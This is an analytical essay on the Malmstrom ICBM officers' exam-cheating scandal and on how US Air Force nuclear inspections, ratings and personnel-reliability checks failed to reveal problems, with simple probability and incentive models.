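An officer could move in small steps from legitimate study with a colleague to cheating by pointing to a wrong answer during an exam. Someone might explain a procedure the night before, then mention that it was likely to come up, and then check the colleague's paper. After that, sending an answer by phone might have seemed like one more favor. Wilson said that those at the center of the ring believed they were helping people.

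Phones nevertheless made it easier to share answers widely. A senior officer correcting papers in the exam room had to know the right answers and could help only a few people at a time. With a phone, one officer could send a full set of answers to 16 people, each of whom could forward it without knowing anything about the subject.

Phones also left a record, unlike older kinds of help. The count of 79 upheld cases therefore mainly reflects sharing by phone. It probably leaves out many officers who only gave hints or checked papers, though the investigators regarded those habits as part of the cause.

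### What squadron leaders knew

The investigators concluded that young officers had received conflicting messages. Senior leaders pressed for very high scores, partly to show that their units were ready for outside inspections. But they also tacitly allowed crew commanders, and even the proctors who were supposed to keep the exams honest, to "take care of" junior officers.

The investigators also surveyed missile officers. In the survey, 60.2 percent agreed "at some level" that their squadron leadership knew of improper behavior, and 10.4 percent chose not to answer, which the investigators considered particularly high. They took the two results together as a sign that squadron leaders had known about misconduct such as collaboration on tests.

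The survey is weaker evidence than its precise percentages make it seem. The Associated Press account doesn't give the number of respondents, so readers can't calculate the margin of error. It is also unclear whether the 60.2 percent who agreed is a share of everyone surveyed or only of those who answered. In the first case, about 67 percent of those who answered agreed; in the second, only about 54 percent of everyone surveyed did.

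The wording is also imprecise. "At some level" combines officers who were certain with those who only leaned toward agreeing, and "improper behavior" could mean anything from a hint to a full set of answers. The Center for Public Integrity went a little beyond the question when it wrote that 60 percent said their leaders knew about the test sharing. The officers were also reporting what they believed about their superiors, after the scandal had become public. Fujii-Takamoto suggests that the publicity may have made officers at Malmstrom more willing to admit problems there. It could also have given them a reason to shift blame to their superiors.

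Other evidence supports the survey's findings. One crew member told investigators that leaders pretended the cheating wasn't happening, and another called the leaders "just another generation of cheaters". The investigators also interviewed squadron and group leaders, most of whom had once been junior missileers. Some said they were more surprised by how the cheating was done than by the fact that it had happened.

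Wilson nevertheless told reporters that the removed commanders had not been aware of the cheating "in any way, shape or form". Both accounts could be partly true, because commanders could have known that officers helped one another in the exam room without knowing about the text messages. They rarely observed exams because they thought their presence would be disruptive and preferred to watch simulator sessions. Knowing about this milder help would still have given them a good reason to look more closely.

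### One officer's choice

A simple model shows how these conditions could lead an otherwise honest officer to accept the answers. Suppose the officer wants a job as an instructor, which would mean far fewer alerts. On self-interest alone, cheating is worthwhile if:

V(p₁ − p₀) > dL + g

V is the value the officer places on the job, p₁ is the chance of getting it by cheating, and p₀ is the chance of getting it honestly. The chance of being caught is d, the loss if caught is L, and g is how much the officer minds acting dishonestly.

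An honest officer's chance of getting the job depends on how many others cheat. Suppose 20 officers compete for ten places on the basis of one month's exams. Their commander first picks from those with three perfect scores, choosing at random if there are more than ten, and fills any remaining places at random from the rest. Officers who cheat always get perfect scores, while honest officers do so 15 percent of the time, the highest estimate from the earlier calculations.

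| Cheats among the other 19 officers | Chance of a place if honest | Chance of a place if cheating | Advantage from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 5 | 33% | 99% | 66 points |
| 9 | 15% | 88% | 73 points |
| 15 | 9% | 60% | 51 points |
| 19 | 7.5% | 50% | 42.5 points |

When nobody else cheats, an honest officer has an even chance. If nine of the others cheat, that chance falls to 15 percent, although the officer knows as much as before. Each additional cheater puts the remaining honest officers at a greater disadvantage and, at first, also makes cheating more rewarding.

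As more officers cheat, the advantage from cheating eventually shrinks, because the cheats compete with one another for the ten places. If everyone cheats, each officer has a 50 percent chance of a place, the same as if everyone had been honest, but now they all risk punishment. One officer can't fix this by becoming honest, because that officer's own chance would fall to 7.5 percent. The officers would all be better off if they could trust one another not to cheat.

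Officers had more at stake than advancement. A score of 95 stands out in a squadron where nearly everyone scores 100. Fujii-Takamoto also quotes the investigators' finding that officers who failed a monthly exam would probably not become instructors, and that existing instructors could lose their positions. Even officers who were already instructors therefore had reason to accept answers.

The chance of being caught must have seemed low, because cheating had gone on for a long time and officers believed their leaders tolerated it. Many crew members thought the rewards justified the risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity. They may have underestimated how the risk builds up over time. Even if the chance of discovery were only 0.5 percent a month, it would reach about 11 percent over two years. Sharing answers by phone also linked the officers' risks, because one seized phone could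 expose everyone who had exchanged messages with its owner. A larger group was therefore easier to discover, which is one reason the spread of cheating should have discouraged others from joining.

Officers probably found it easier to cheat as cheating became more common. One focus-group participant said that when people see leaders tolerate compromises, they can talk themselves into things they would not ordinarily do. Similarly, Warren was at first "repulsed" at the idea of cheating but later helped junior officers cheat and accepted help too.

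An honest officer could also have reported the others. Col. Robert Stanley, the wing commander who resigned, complained that not one airman had done so, and Secretary James said that a single person speaking up could have made things very different. Reporting would have helped every honest officer in the wing, but the officer who did it might have ended a friend's career and then had to spend 24 hours underground with another friend of the accused.

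Reporting became harder as more people took part. Of the 79 officers in the upheld cases, 67 had received answers, so they could hardly report the exchange without exposing themselves. Officers who had only stayed silent faced a similar problem, because silence was also an offense and became harder to explain each month. Anyone who believed squadron leaders already knew had little reason to expect a report to change anything.

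The model doesn't show that most officers reasoned this way. In the model, officers are strangers competing for jobs, while the investigators described people who were loyal to one another and often shared answers out of kindness. Kindness and competition could easily reinforce each other, because if officers needed a perfect score to advance, letting a friend hand in a 95 could feel like a failure to help.

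### Whether anyone needed the answers to pass

Lowther and Wilson both said that the officers had not needed the answers to pass. The retest described earlier gives this only limited support, because the suspended officers did not take it. Former missileers also told NPR that crews performed well in the monthly simulator sessions, where they could not cheat.

Lowther had access to the investigation's evidence, including interviews with many officers. But the officers' testimony about their motives may be unreliable, because it is less embarrassing to admit to cheating for a perfect score than to cheating just to pass. The published breakdown of the 79 cases also doesn't show how those officers scored on exams they took unaided.

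Judging the claim one exam at a time also ignores how the risk of failing adds up over a year. If the historical pass rate of about 97 percent applied to each of the year's 36 exams, the average officer would have failed about one of them (36 × 0.03 = 1.08). Some officers would have failed more often and others hardly ever. For those who would have failed occasionally, shared answers reduced the risk of retraining and a damaged career, even if they would have passed most exams without help.

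As a crew commander at another base, Warren looked out for junior officers and "made sure they didn't fail". This may have involved only hints, but it shows that some help was meant to help officers pass. Most of the officers at Malmstrom could probably have passed most of their exams honestly, as Wilson said. The evidence doesn't support Lowther's stronger claim that none of them cheated to pass.

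## What inspection ratings told commanders

Officers at Malmstrom shared exam answers, which made their scores unreliable, but commanders above the wing also had inspection ratings. Inspectors came from outside the wing, and officers could not improve a rating by texting one another answers, so ratings were the obvious check on the exam scores. What a commander could learn from a rating depended on what the inspectors looked at, how strictly they graded it, and how much they left out in reducing hundreds of observations to one word.

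### What inspectors missed before the Minot flight

The Minot flight of August 2007 is an unusually good test of the inspections because investigators later found out what the crews had been doing wrong and could compare it with what inspectors had reported.

According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the crew that opened the storage facility had to check every missile inside before any other work began, which should have taken about 45 minutes. The convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew then each had to check the missiles again. Before the flight, planners had swapped one set of six missiles for another, but the crews' documents still listed the original set, which had nuclear warheads on board. None of the four groups at Minot checked the missiles properly, but a convoy crew at Barksdale did and found the warheads.

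These shortcuts were established habits. Crews at the B-52 bases had started connecting the trailer while the first check was still going on, to save time. Minot had once marked its harmless missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used only a sheet of paper. Bomber units had also dropped the formal change of custody, in which each group checked the serial numbers and signed for the weapons before taking them over. The missile force still did this with its warheads.

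Surety inspectors regularly examined all of these stages, from storage to acceptance by the aircrew. Yet the Defense Science Board, reviewing the inspection system in December 2008, could not find an inspection report that identified the departures from procedure. No inspection had led anyone to question the loss of the custody checks. Hurried checks would have been easy to miss, since crews can be careful while an inspector is watching, but a missing signature would have been missing during the inspection too. Inspectors probably saw the shortened procedure and took it for the normal one.

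Figures in *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), by the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, show that Air Force units passed 333 of 406 nuclear surety inspections from 1988 to 2005, or 82 percent. In fiscal years 2006 and 2007, they passed all 18. If the pass rate had stayed at 82 percent, the chance of 18 straight passes would have been about 3 percent. This is only suggestive, since anyone who searches two decades of results will find an unusual stretch somewhere. But the run ended just as the Minot flight exposed years of bad practice.

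The Air Force then made the inspections stricter, and units failed five of 22 in 2008, according to The Washington Times (2009). The units are unlikely to have become that much worse in a year of close scrutiny. Much of the change probably came from the stricter inspections, so a commander could not compare a 2007 rating with one from 2008.

The inspection system had nevertheless reassured senior officers. One commander told the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management that learning people were not following technical orders was a "shock." The task force found that reaction surprising, since commanders' own staffs and inspectors regularly examined those areas. In its internal review of early 2008, the Air Force called nuclear surety sound but concluded that the inspection programs needed standardization (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force conducts nuclear policy and procedures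 review*). In February 2008 a senior Air Force general told the Senate that the service still had confidence in its inspection framework (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*).

### Twenty satisfactory ratings out of 21

From September 2007 to April 2008, inspectors rated 20 of 21 inspections satisfactory and one unsatisfactory. The Defense Science Board found this hard to believe because inspectors should have been most alert after the Minot flight, and the Board's own members had found confusion and questionable practices in bomber units weeks after it. The number alone is less striking, since at the earlier pass rate of 82 percent, units would pass at least 20 of 21 inspections by chance about 9 percent of the time.

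Stronger evidence comes from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, whose inspectors carry out the DNSI. They took part in these inspections and judged five of the units unsatisfactory. The Board wrote that the Air Force's ratings did not reflect these findings, which suggests that all five units had passed. In that case, the agency's inspectors disagreed with five of the 20 satisfactory ratings, or 25 percent. If the five included the one unit the Air Force also failed, they disagreed with four, or 20 percent. By the agency's standard, the Air Force teams caught at most one of the five failing units.

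Both percentages are calculated as if the agency took part in all 21 inspections, but the Board did not say how many it joined. On the normal schedule of a DNSI every 60 months and an NSI every 18, outside inspectors would have joined about three in ten, or roughly six of the 21. Five reversals out of six would be 83 percent. The agency may well have joined more inspections than usual after the Minot flight, so the share of reversals among the units that both teams saw is probably in between. The 21 also included limited inspections, which cover only part of a unit's work. The Board did not name the five units or describe their deficiencies, so it is unclear whether the two teams noticed different things or graded the same things differently.

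### Why two teams gave different ratings

The two teams watched the same activities at the same time, so the disagreement had to come from the inspectors and their rules.

In the early 1990s the Air Force replaced its regulations with vaguer instructions, which tended to specify what units had to achieve but not how. Inspectors and units both complained to the Defense Science Board about the resulting arguments, some of which were between inspectors. In an October 2008 recovery plan, the Air Force acknowledged that it had no process for agreeing with the Defense Threat Reduction Agency on how to interpret the Pentagon's inspection manual, and that this had led to disagreements over grading. The problem lasted for years. The Defense Science Board's *Air Force Nuclear Enterprise Follow-on Review* (2013) describes a security unit in Europe that followed the published guidance, but the inspector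 who had written it objected that the unit had not done what the guidance was meant to require.

Air Force inspectors were also short of training and experience. The service had no formal course or qualification requirements for them. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency offered the only available course, and it taught the first class in April 2008, the last month of the period in question. Inspectors' average experience in nuclear jobs fell from 8.5 years in 2003 to 4.9 years in 2007, according to the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management. A team might borrow as many as half its members from other organizations. Some inspectors also saw teaching and mentoring the people they graded as part of their job, which the Board thought could make them too sympathetic.

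Air Force leniency toward its own units may be part of the explanation, but the Board did not recommend taking inspections away from the service. It argued that a unit takes findings more seriously when they carry the authority of its own higher commander. It also noted that the outside teams, though more objective, had done little to identify systemic problems. The Board preferred that the agency stop inspecting units in parallel and assess the Air Force's inspectors instead.

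Disagreement between the two teams had almost no effect under the existing arrangement. The Air Force team's rating stood even if the teams later resolved their differences, and senior Defense Department leaders did not review the agency's reports. An official who saw a "satisfactory" rating might therefore never learn that a second team at the same site would have failed the unit.

The Board judged the Navy's system sound, and several of its features addressed these weaknesses. Inspectors had to cite a Navy instruction or manual for every finding, which left less room for personal interpretation. Two standing groups inspected 20 submarine crews every 15 months, so they had constant practice on similar units. Before each inspection, the Navy and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency agreed on which functions each would examine. They issued a joint report, so a crew could not receive two conflicting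 verdicts.

The Board had less evidence for this favorable judgment than for its criticism of the Air Force. It looked at the Navy in less depth because nobody had expressed dissatisfaction with the Navy's inspections. It relied on interviews in which sailors of all ranks agreed that the inspections were effective, and it published no pass rates or comparisons between teams. People can be satisfied with an inspection that misses problems. The Navy's results also went no higher than the submarine force's own commanders, and the Board asked the Chief of Naval Operations to have significant findings sent further up.

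### Malmstrom in August and October 2013

Global Strike Command inspected the 341st Missile Wing at Malmstrom from 5 to 13 August 2013 and graded it in 13 areas. According to a statement by the wing commander, Colonel Stanley, the wing earned "outstanding" or "excellent" in ten areas and "satisfactory" in one (341st Missile Wing, 2013). The inspectors rated two related areas "unacceptable" because of the same deficiency, which was enough to fail the whole wing.

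The Air Force attributed the failure to "tactical-level errors" in one of several exercises and would not say more. In May 2014, the Associated Press obtained an internal review that gave the details. In the exercise, security forces had not retaken a missile silo from hostile intruders quickly enough. Flathead Beacon's *Malmstrom Air Force Security Failed Nuke Test* (2014) reported that the review called this a "critical deficiency" and blamed insufficient training, including a lack of familiarity with complex scenarios. Stanley complained that the inspectors had simulated the attack in a way the wing had never seen, and that the airmen were "off by a matter of seconds".

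Stanley offered the unfamiliar scenario as an excuse, but unfamiliarity also makes such an exercise informative. A team that does well only in rehearsed drills may not do well against real attackers, who would not follow the script. After the August failure exposed a gap in training, the internal review recommended more varied exercises. Lt. Gen. James Kowalski, then head of Global Strike Command, told Burns (2013, *Air Force nuclear unit fails key security test*) that launch operations played no part in the failure, so it is not evidence about the honesty of the missile crews' exams.

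Inspectors returned for a limited inspection from 21 to 24 October, while the answer sharing described earlier was still going on. They found no errors or deficiencies, and Stanley announced that the wing's people were "walking out with a perfect score", according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Malmstrom earns highest possible grade on Limited Nuclear Surety Inspection*.

A limited inspection retests the areas in which a unit fell short, within 90 days of the failure. About 12 inspectors carried out F.E. Warren's in March 2009, compared with 65 or more for a full inspection, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. At Malmstrom the repeat covered only the security portion, and the wing had more than two months to prepare, knowing what would be tested. The October result is good evidence that the security forces could now do what they had failed to do in August, at least while inspectors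 were present, but it adds no evidence about the rest of the wing.

Even a full inspection would probably not have uncovered the cheating. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Inspection System* (2015) requires launch crews to demonstrate that they know safety rules and procedures for handling nuclear orders. If the 2013 rules were similar, inspectors would have tested the crews directly. Most crews would have done well, since the retest of January 2014 suggests that most missileers knew the material, and inspectors could have correctly judged them competent. To find the cheating, someone had to check whether the monthly scores were genuine, for example by comparing them with scores on an exam that no one at the wing had seen.

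Minot came closer to producing such a warning. In March 2013 its missile crews earned the equivalent of a "D" on a simulator test of launch operations, but the wing still passed the inspection, so a commander who looked only at the overall result would not have seen the poor score. The wing later took 17 officers off launch duty, though the Associated Press subsequently gave the number as 19. According to the Flathead Beacon, Air Force documents also contained hints of possible exam cheating at Minot many months before the scandal at Malmstrom.

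### Why one serious error makes a rating unstable

Stanley compared the August inspection to a physics problem with five pages of calculations, for which a student gets no credit if the answer is off by a decimal. The Air Force graded other inspections the same way. When Minot's bomb wing failed in May 2008, its command explained that even incorrect tire pressure on a transport vehicle could make the overall grade unsatisfactory, according to *No Meltdown* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. This standard was meant to show that no lapse was acceptable. But if one serious error fails a wing, the result depends heavily on luck.

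Suppose that inspectors grade 500 actions, that any error counts as serious, and that a wing performs each action correctly 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of a clean inspection is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, so even this very reliable wing would fail about two inspections in five. The table shows how the result depends on the wing's reliability and the size of the inspection.

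| Reliability on each action | Chance of a clean inspection with 500 actions | Chance that two such inspections give different results | Chance of a clean inspection with 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 37% | 46% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 61% | 48% | 90% |
| 99.95% | 78% | 34% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 95% | 9% | 99% |

A wing whose reliability stayed at 99.9 percent across two inspections would pass one and fail the other almost half the time. Its commander might conclude that new leadership or extra drills had improved the wing, or that standards had collapsed.

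The rule is also a poor way to compare wings. Suppose one wing is 99.9 percent reliable and another is 99.8 percent reliable, so the second makes twice as many errors. If each has one inspection, there is a 38 percent chance that the better wing passes and the worse one fails, a 14 percent chance of the reverse, and a 47 percent chance that both get the same rating.

A perfect inspection result is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. A wing that performed only 99.4 percent of actions correctly would still complete 500 actions without an error about 5 percent of the time. To rule out an error rate above one in a thousand with 95 percent confidence, inspectors would need to see almost 3,000 consecutive error-free actions. A limited inspection is much easier to pass without an error because it involves fewer actions. If Malmstrom's October inspection had covered 100 actions, a wing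 with 99.8 percent reliability would have had about an 80 percent chance of a perfect score.

The figure of 500 is only an illustration, and the model exaggerates the role of luck because it treats errors as independent, which real errors are not. A security team without the right training will probably fail the same exercise every time, so its failure reflects a real weakness rather than luck. The internal review suggests that this happened at Malmstrom, although Stanley's claim about a few seconds points toward bad luck. Inspectors also forgive many small errors, which raises the pass rate but makes it depend on how each inspection team defines "serious".

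Malmstrom's longer record gives some reason to think it was weaker than the other wings, but does not settle the question. Kowalski said that the command had conducted 14 surety inspections since early 2010, and that the only two failures were both at Malmstrom. If those inspections were spread evenly over three missile wings and three bomber wings, and all six were equally good, two failures would both occur at the same wing about 11 percent of the time. Malmstrom also failed in 2008, but so did the other two missile wings.

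Commanders seem to have understood that a failed inspection could mean little about a wing's capability. After the August inspection, Air Force Global Strike Command's *341st Missile Wing receives unsatisfactory rating in inspection* quoted Kowalski as saying that a failure does not mean a wing is unable to accomplish its mission. Stanley insisted that there was no question about the wing's capability. The internal review, however, found that the inability to retake a silo detracted from the wing's day-to-day mission. Yet the wing's leaders treated a clean repeat of part of the inspection in October as proof of excellence. By the reasoning Kowalski and Stanley applied to one failed exercise, that result could not show that the wing was outstanding.

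Kowalski also found the trend encouraging. Inspectors had found a growing number of problems at the missile wings after 2009, but the number had declined since 2011. He told Burns that inspections had become more rigorous and were spurring change. That is plausible, but the numbers would look the same if units had learned which items inspectors checked. To tell these explanations apart, commanders needed evidence from checks that units had not prepared for, and they had little of it. In 2008, the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management had noted that units got 72 hours' warning of even "no-notice" inspections, compared with less than an hour during the Cold War.

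Outsiders can no longer follow the trend because, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), a revised Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction of March 2017 classified both passing and failing grades.

### "Thoroughly professional" in April 2013

Four months before Malmstrom failed its inspection, the Air Force received a report on its whole nuclear enterprise from a Defense Science Board task force led by General Welch. The review offered a more considered judgment than an inspection could. In a memo introducing the report, Welch wrote that the nuclear forces were "thoroughly professional, disciplined, committed to the mission" and were carrying out that mission effectively.

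The task force had spent August to December 2012 visiting units and holding discussions, and its list of bases included Malmstrom, where missileers had already been sharing test answers for months. The reviewers' method was poorly suited to discovering this because they relied on what people told them and left out unconfirmed perceptions unless those came up repeatedly. That is a sensible way to avoid passing on gossip, but officers who shared answers had good reason not to mention it.

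The rest of the report was far less reassuring than the memo's opening. Its section on the zeal for perfection and the inspection culture described senior people supervising routine tasks because they felt their units must not make a mistake in front of inspectors. Even a major finding could be trivial. Inspectors at one base declared one because identification stickers on PRP files were 1.5 inches in size instead of the required 2. The task force wanted units to inspect themselves in pursuit of excellence, but many were motivated to "just do well" on outside inspections. The task force did not connect any of this to exams, but a year later Holmes's team found the same kind of pressure behind the cheating.

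Air Force leaders mostly took away the good news. After a briefing from Welch, General Welsh, the chief of staff, emailed other generals that Welch's view of mission performance was positive and raised no concerns suggesting "a larger, hidden problem in this area". The Associated Press reported the email about a week after the firings at Malmstrom, in *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* (Burns, 2014). By then, a spokeswoman said Welsh had understood the report to be about organization and other aspects of the mission, and not primarily about personnel and attitudes.

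That explanation is hard to accept in full, because the task force's written instructions asked for a review of cultural indicators across the enterprise and listed airmen's attitudes and behaviors. In Welsh's defense, the email was about mission performance, and he did not depend on this report alone. He told the Associated Press in November 2013 that he had known of bad behavioral trends in the missile force, including high rates of spouse abuse, and that in the fall of 2012 he had asked its commander to deal with them.

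Welch did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the 2013 report. He was by then working on the Independent Review, which also examined the demand for perfection and reached much harsher conclusions about the leaders who imposed it than the 2013 report had.

The 2013 judgment was partly right. Most missileers probably knew their jobs, and the force may well have been performing its mission effectively. The word "disciplined" is much harder to defend, given how many of Malmstrom's missileers exchanged exam answers, some possibly in the same months that the reviewers were visiting.

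## How preparing for inspections displaced the work itself

Inspection ratings gave commanders an uncertain picture of their units, and earning them took units a great deal of time. Every inspection took people away from their ordinary duties to prepare, to work in front of the inspectors, and then to correct whatever the inspectors found. After the Minot flight of 2007, the Air Force added so many inspections that some units no longer had time to finish the corrections.

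### From one error to the next

The Department of Defense's Independent Review described a cycle that could start with any misstep by a wing or a submarine crew. Higher headquarters responded with stricter inspections, which left a unit already short of people and experience with less time to train. The unit became less proficient and made more mistakes. The reviewers called this a "downward spiral" that left units "over-worked, over-evaluated, over-drilled, over-observed, and under-trained".

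Malmstrom is a clear example of the early steps. In the fall of 2008, about 90 inspectors spent 15 days examining the wing, according to the 341st Missile Wing's *Inspectors complete look at Malmstrom operations*. The general in charge of the missile force had told them to "look deeper, look harder, and look longer", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The inspectors found deficiencies in two key areas, so the wing had to prepare for another test within 90 days.

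Headquarters also wrote new rules. The Independent Review found that after a failed inspection or an embarrassing incident, officials often added a procedure to make sure it could never happen again, and that they were more likely to add to existing directions than to filter them. By 2012, airmen who looked after weapon vaults in Europe had to work from 16 documents, and the main one dated from January 2005. The Defense Science Board warned that scattering instructions this way could lead to critical mistakes.

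Units responded to the inspections by rehearsing. The Board found that they held small exercises to prepare for wing-level exercises, which prepared the wing for outside inspectors. When headquarters reduced the number of outside inspections, internal exercises filled some of the time this freed. Inspectors admired good preparation. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *'You aced it'* quotes the chief inspector praising the wing's people, then the 341st Space Wing, as a group that "really knows how to prepare for and execute an inspection".

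The work of correcting problems suffered most, because the same people had to prepare for an inspection, go through it, and then fix what it revealed. The Defense Science Board's *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (2011) reviewed the changes made since the Minot flight. Units complained to the Board that the next inspection arrived before they had finished fixing the problems from the last one, and the Board saw evidence that they were right.

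Inspection teams also competed with units for experienced people. In August 2010, nearly 48 percent of the senior sergeants in nuclear weapons maintenance worked at higher headquarters, where they wrote policies or carried out inspections, while the rest supervised the maintenance work. The Air Force could not train replacements quickly, since it takes about 16 years to produce a qualified master sergeant.

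Such a cycle fades or grows depending on how many extra days of inspection and preparation follow each error (a) and how many further errors each of those days causes by displacing training (b). Each error then leads to ab more. If ab is less than 1, the cycle fades, and a single error results in 1/(1 − ab) errors in total, including the first. With ten extra days per error and 0.05 further errors per day, ab is 0.5 and the total is two. With 0.1 further errors per day, ab is 1 and the cycle never ends.

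The value of b can also be negative, because an inspection that exposes a bad habit prevents errors. The Board believed that the extra inspections had worked at first. By 2010 it considered the risk of another unauthorized transfer of weapons to be near zero and the continued intensity of inspections to be counterproductive. In the model, this means b started below zero and rose as inspectors had fewer serious problems left to find.

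Nobody measured a or b. Good evidence shows that errors led to more inspections and that inspections took up time, but the claim that the lost time led to more errors relies mainly on what service members told reviewers. Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, agreed that inspections had "gone amok" but pointed out that the Board had not described in detail how the added inspections had changed the units' proficiency.

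Events at Minot in 2013 partly fit the cycle. After missile crews did poorly in the March inspection, leaders took 17 of the wing's 150 launch officers off duty for at least 60 days (Burns, 2013, *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers*). If each of the 17 had been standing eight alerts a month, the other 133 would have had to cover about 270 extra alerts in two months, or about two each. Removing the 17 therefore increased the remaining crews' workload, but it also gave those officers time to retrain, which may have been worth the extra work.

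### How much time inspections took

| Unit | Period | Recorded load |
|---|---|---|
| Minot Air Force Base, both wings | 2008 | 69 days without special activity, including weekends and holidays |
| Minot Air Force Base, both wings | 2009 | 65 such days |
| Minot Air Force Base, both wings | January to August 2010 | 25 such days |
| Minot's missile wing | 2013 | 32 inspections and similar events, over more than 100 days, taking 293 leadership days |
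| Missile maintenance unit at Bangor, Washington (Navy) | The year before the reviewers' 2014 visit | 100 inspections by outside agencies |
| Munitions support squadron in Europe | About 2012 | 60 inspectors for a unit of 135 people |

"Special activity" at Minot included inspections, exercises and visits from headquarters or Congress. A year has 104 weekend days, so the base must have had special activity on at least 39 of them in 2009. But Minot has two wings, and the base counted a day as free only if neither had an event, so each wing probably had more free days than the table lists. It is also unclear from these numbers whether the load fell by 2013, because the 2013 figures cover only one wing and leave out 59 separate visits.

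The 293 leadership days count the time of squadron commanders and their superiors, but not of the airmen and junior officers who probably did most of the preparation. At 230 working days a year, the total is the full-time work of about 1.3 commanders. Split equally among 15 commanders, it would be about 20 days each, or roughly a month of work. This is a heavy burden, but it doesn't prove that inspection had become the mission. The units' own mission briefings are better evidence of displacement. The Independent Review found that some of them described the unit's daily focus in terms of what inspectors examined.

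Bangor's 100 inspections come to about two a week, and when the reviewers arrived, the unit had hosted outside inspectors for five weeks in a row. In 2008 the Defense Science Board had judged the Navy's inspections of submarine crews sound, so a service could inspect its crews well and still overload a shore unit that answered to many agencies.

The 135-person squadron belonged to a group of small units that look after US nuclear weapons at allied air bases. During the inspection, three inspectors for every technician crowded into a maintenance trailer, according to the Defense Science Board. Some inspectors attended such inspections for their own training. In its 2011 assessment, the Board described eight or ten inspectors watching two technicians and questioned whether such an artificial inspection was valid. Inspectors also made technicians record every nick on worn practice weapons, which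 could add more than an hour to a 30-minute task. If an inspector did not see a step while talking to a colleague, the inspection team could treat the step as not done, and at least one unit failed as a result.

### Checking the files of the Personnel Reliability Program

The PRP is the clearest example of how units could satisfy inspectors without making the weapons safer. It is meant to ensure that people who work with nuclear weapons are emotionally stable, physically capable and reliable. Under the Pentagon's rules, a commander must have no reasonable doubt about a person's reliability. An earlier version required reliability beyond any doubt, which nobody can establish. When the Defense Science Board asked commanders about the standard in 2010, none quoted the current wording.

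Inspectors couldn't easily check a commander's judgment of someone's character, so they checked files. At one squadron in Europe, a single PRP monitor maintained the records of 142 people, and nine inspectors examined them. The Board found in 2013 that inspection teams concentrated on medical and administrative details and largely ignored job performance. The undersized stickers that one team declared a major finding were status labels on PRP files, and their size was irrelevant to whether anyone was fit for duty.

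By then, the written rules set a 95 percent standard for record checks instead of 100 percent and limited inspectors to the previous five years. A recertification had to cover only the period since the last one. But units reported that inspectors still went further back, and commanders expected criticism for decisions made before they or the person under review had arrived. Units therefore audited the same old files repeatedly, and one recertification considered a high school football injury. Reviews for a first certification often went back to early high school, although a top secret clearance required only ten years of history.

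A medical official who supported four nuclear sites verbally ordered a complete review of every newcomer's records. This could keep a person from productive work for six to eight weeks. The Independent Review found that the order conflicted with Pentagon and Air Force directives, and that nobody in the chain of command had objected.

Units also suspended people before anyone had found a problem. An airman who went off base for a routine filling lost PRP certification until medical staff confirmed there was no cause for concern, which could take three to five days. The Pentagon's rules required only a follow-up after treatment. A sprained ankle, an eye exam or the routine five-year review of a security clearance could lead to suspension too.

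These suspensions left the rest of the unit with more work. In 2010 a typical unit had 90 percent or less of its authorized staff, and it was not unusual for another 10 percent to be under suspension. With 80 percent of the authorized staff available, each person has to work 25 percent longer for the unit to do the same work, so a 40-hour week becomes 50 hours.

The practice also undermined the program by changing how people behaved. Some conscientious people skipped medical exams and treatment they needed because they did not want to let their teams down. Others claimed to be under stress to escape unpleasant duties, which service members called "playing the card". As a result, the records could be wrong about who was fit and reliable. Commanders and PRP monitors told reviewers that they worried much more about stress from work, family and money than about the effects of medicines, but the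 paperwork mostly concerned medical care.

### Why commanders kept practices they could have dropped

By 2014 the Pentagon had removed most of the excessive demands from its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) directive. Yet the Independent Review found no commander who had ordered an end to the extra practices. Most commanders acknowledged that they kept the practices to guard against inspection findings, not because they learned anything useful about their people from them.

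Their caution made sense given how inspectors worked. Suppose 142 people each have four medical appointments a year, and inspectors come every 18 months. The unit then has 852 appointments to account for. If commanders trusted people to report back, and people did so correctly 99.5 percent of the time, the unit would have about four omissions and only a 1.4 percent chance (0.995⁸⁵²) of having none. Even at 99.9 percent, the chance of having none would be only 43 percent. Inspectors who read every file would therefore probably find an error, even though almost everyone had followed the rules and the few omissions might not have affected safety.

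Automatic suspension required everyone to visit the medical office before returning to work, which left a record. The practice meant longer shifts and lost days for the whole unit, while a bad finding largely hurt the commander. A commander who trusted the new directive also had to trust every inspector to follow it, because one who didn't could be enough to cause a failure.

Some commanders may not have known they had a choice. The Defense Science Board found that people widely attributed the extra practices to Air Force directives, though lower headquarters had added them. Inspection reports also passed from unit to unit, and commanders treated a criticism of one unit as a new requirement for all, so the standard could rise without anyone deciding to raise it. A squadron commander might also have lacked the authority to cancel an extra rule written by a superior headquarters.

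The Independent Review also gave the less flattering explanation that, after years of these procedures, too many leaders preferred them because following a procedure meant they did not have to take responsibility for deciding who was fit for duty. The reviewers did not say how many commanders they had asked, so their finding does not rule out exceptions elsewhere. But it fits what the Board and its predecessor had seen over more than 15 years, when each attempt to reform the PRP produced only a brief improvement.

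### How fear of findings hid weaknesses

Secretary James said in January 2014 that the need for perfection had created "a climate of undue stress and fear", according to Garamone's *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force*. People who expect punishment for small errors have a reason not to report large ones. The Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review*, which followed visits to all the operational nuclear bases in 2014, identified a category of problems that were common knowledge in the field but that nobody had told leaders about.

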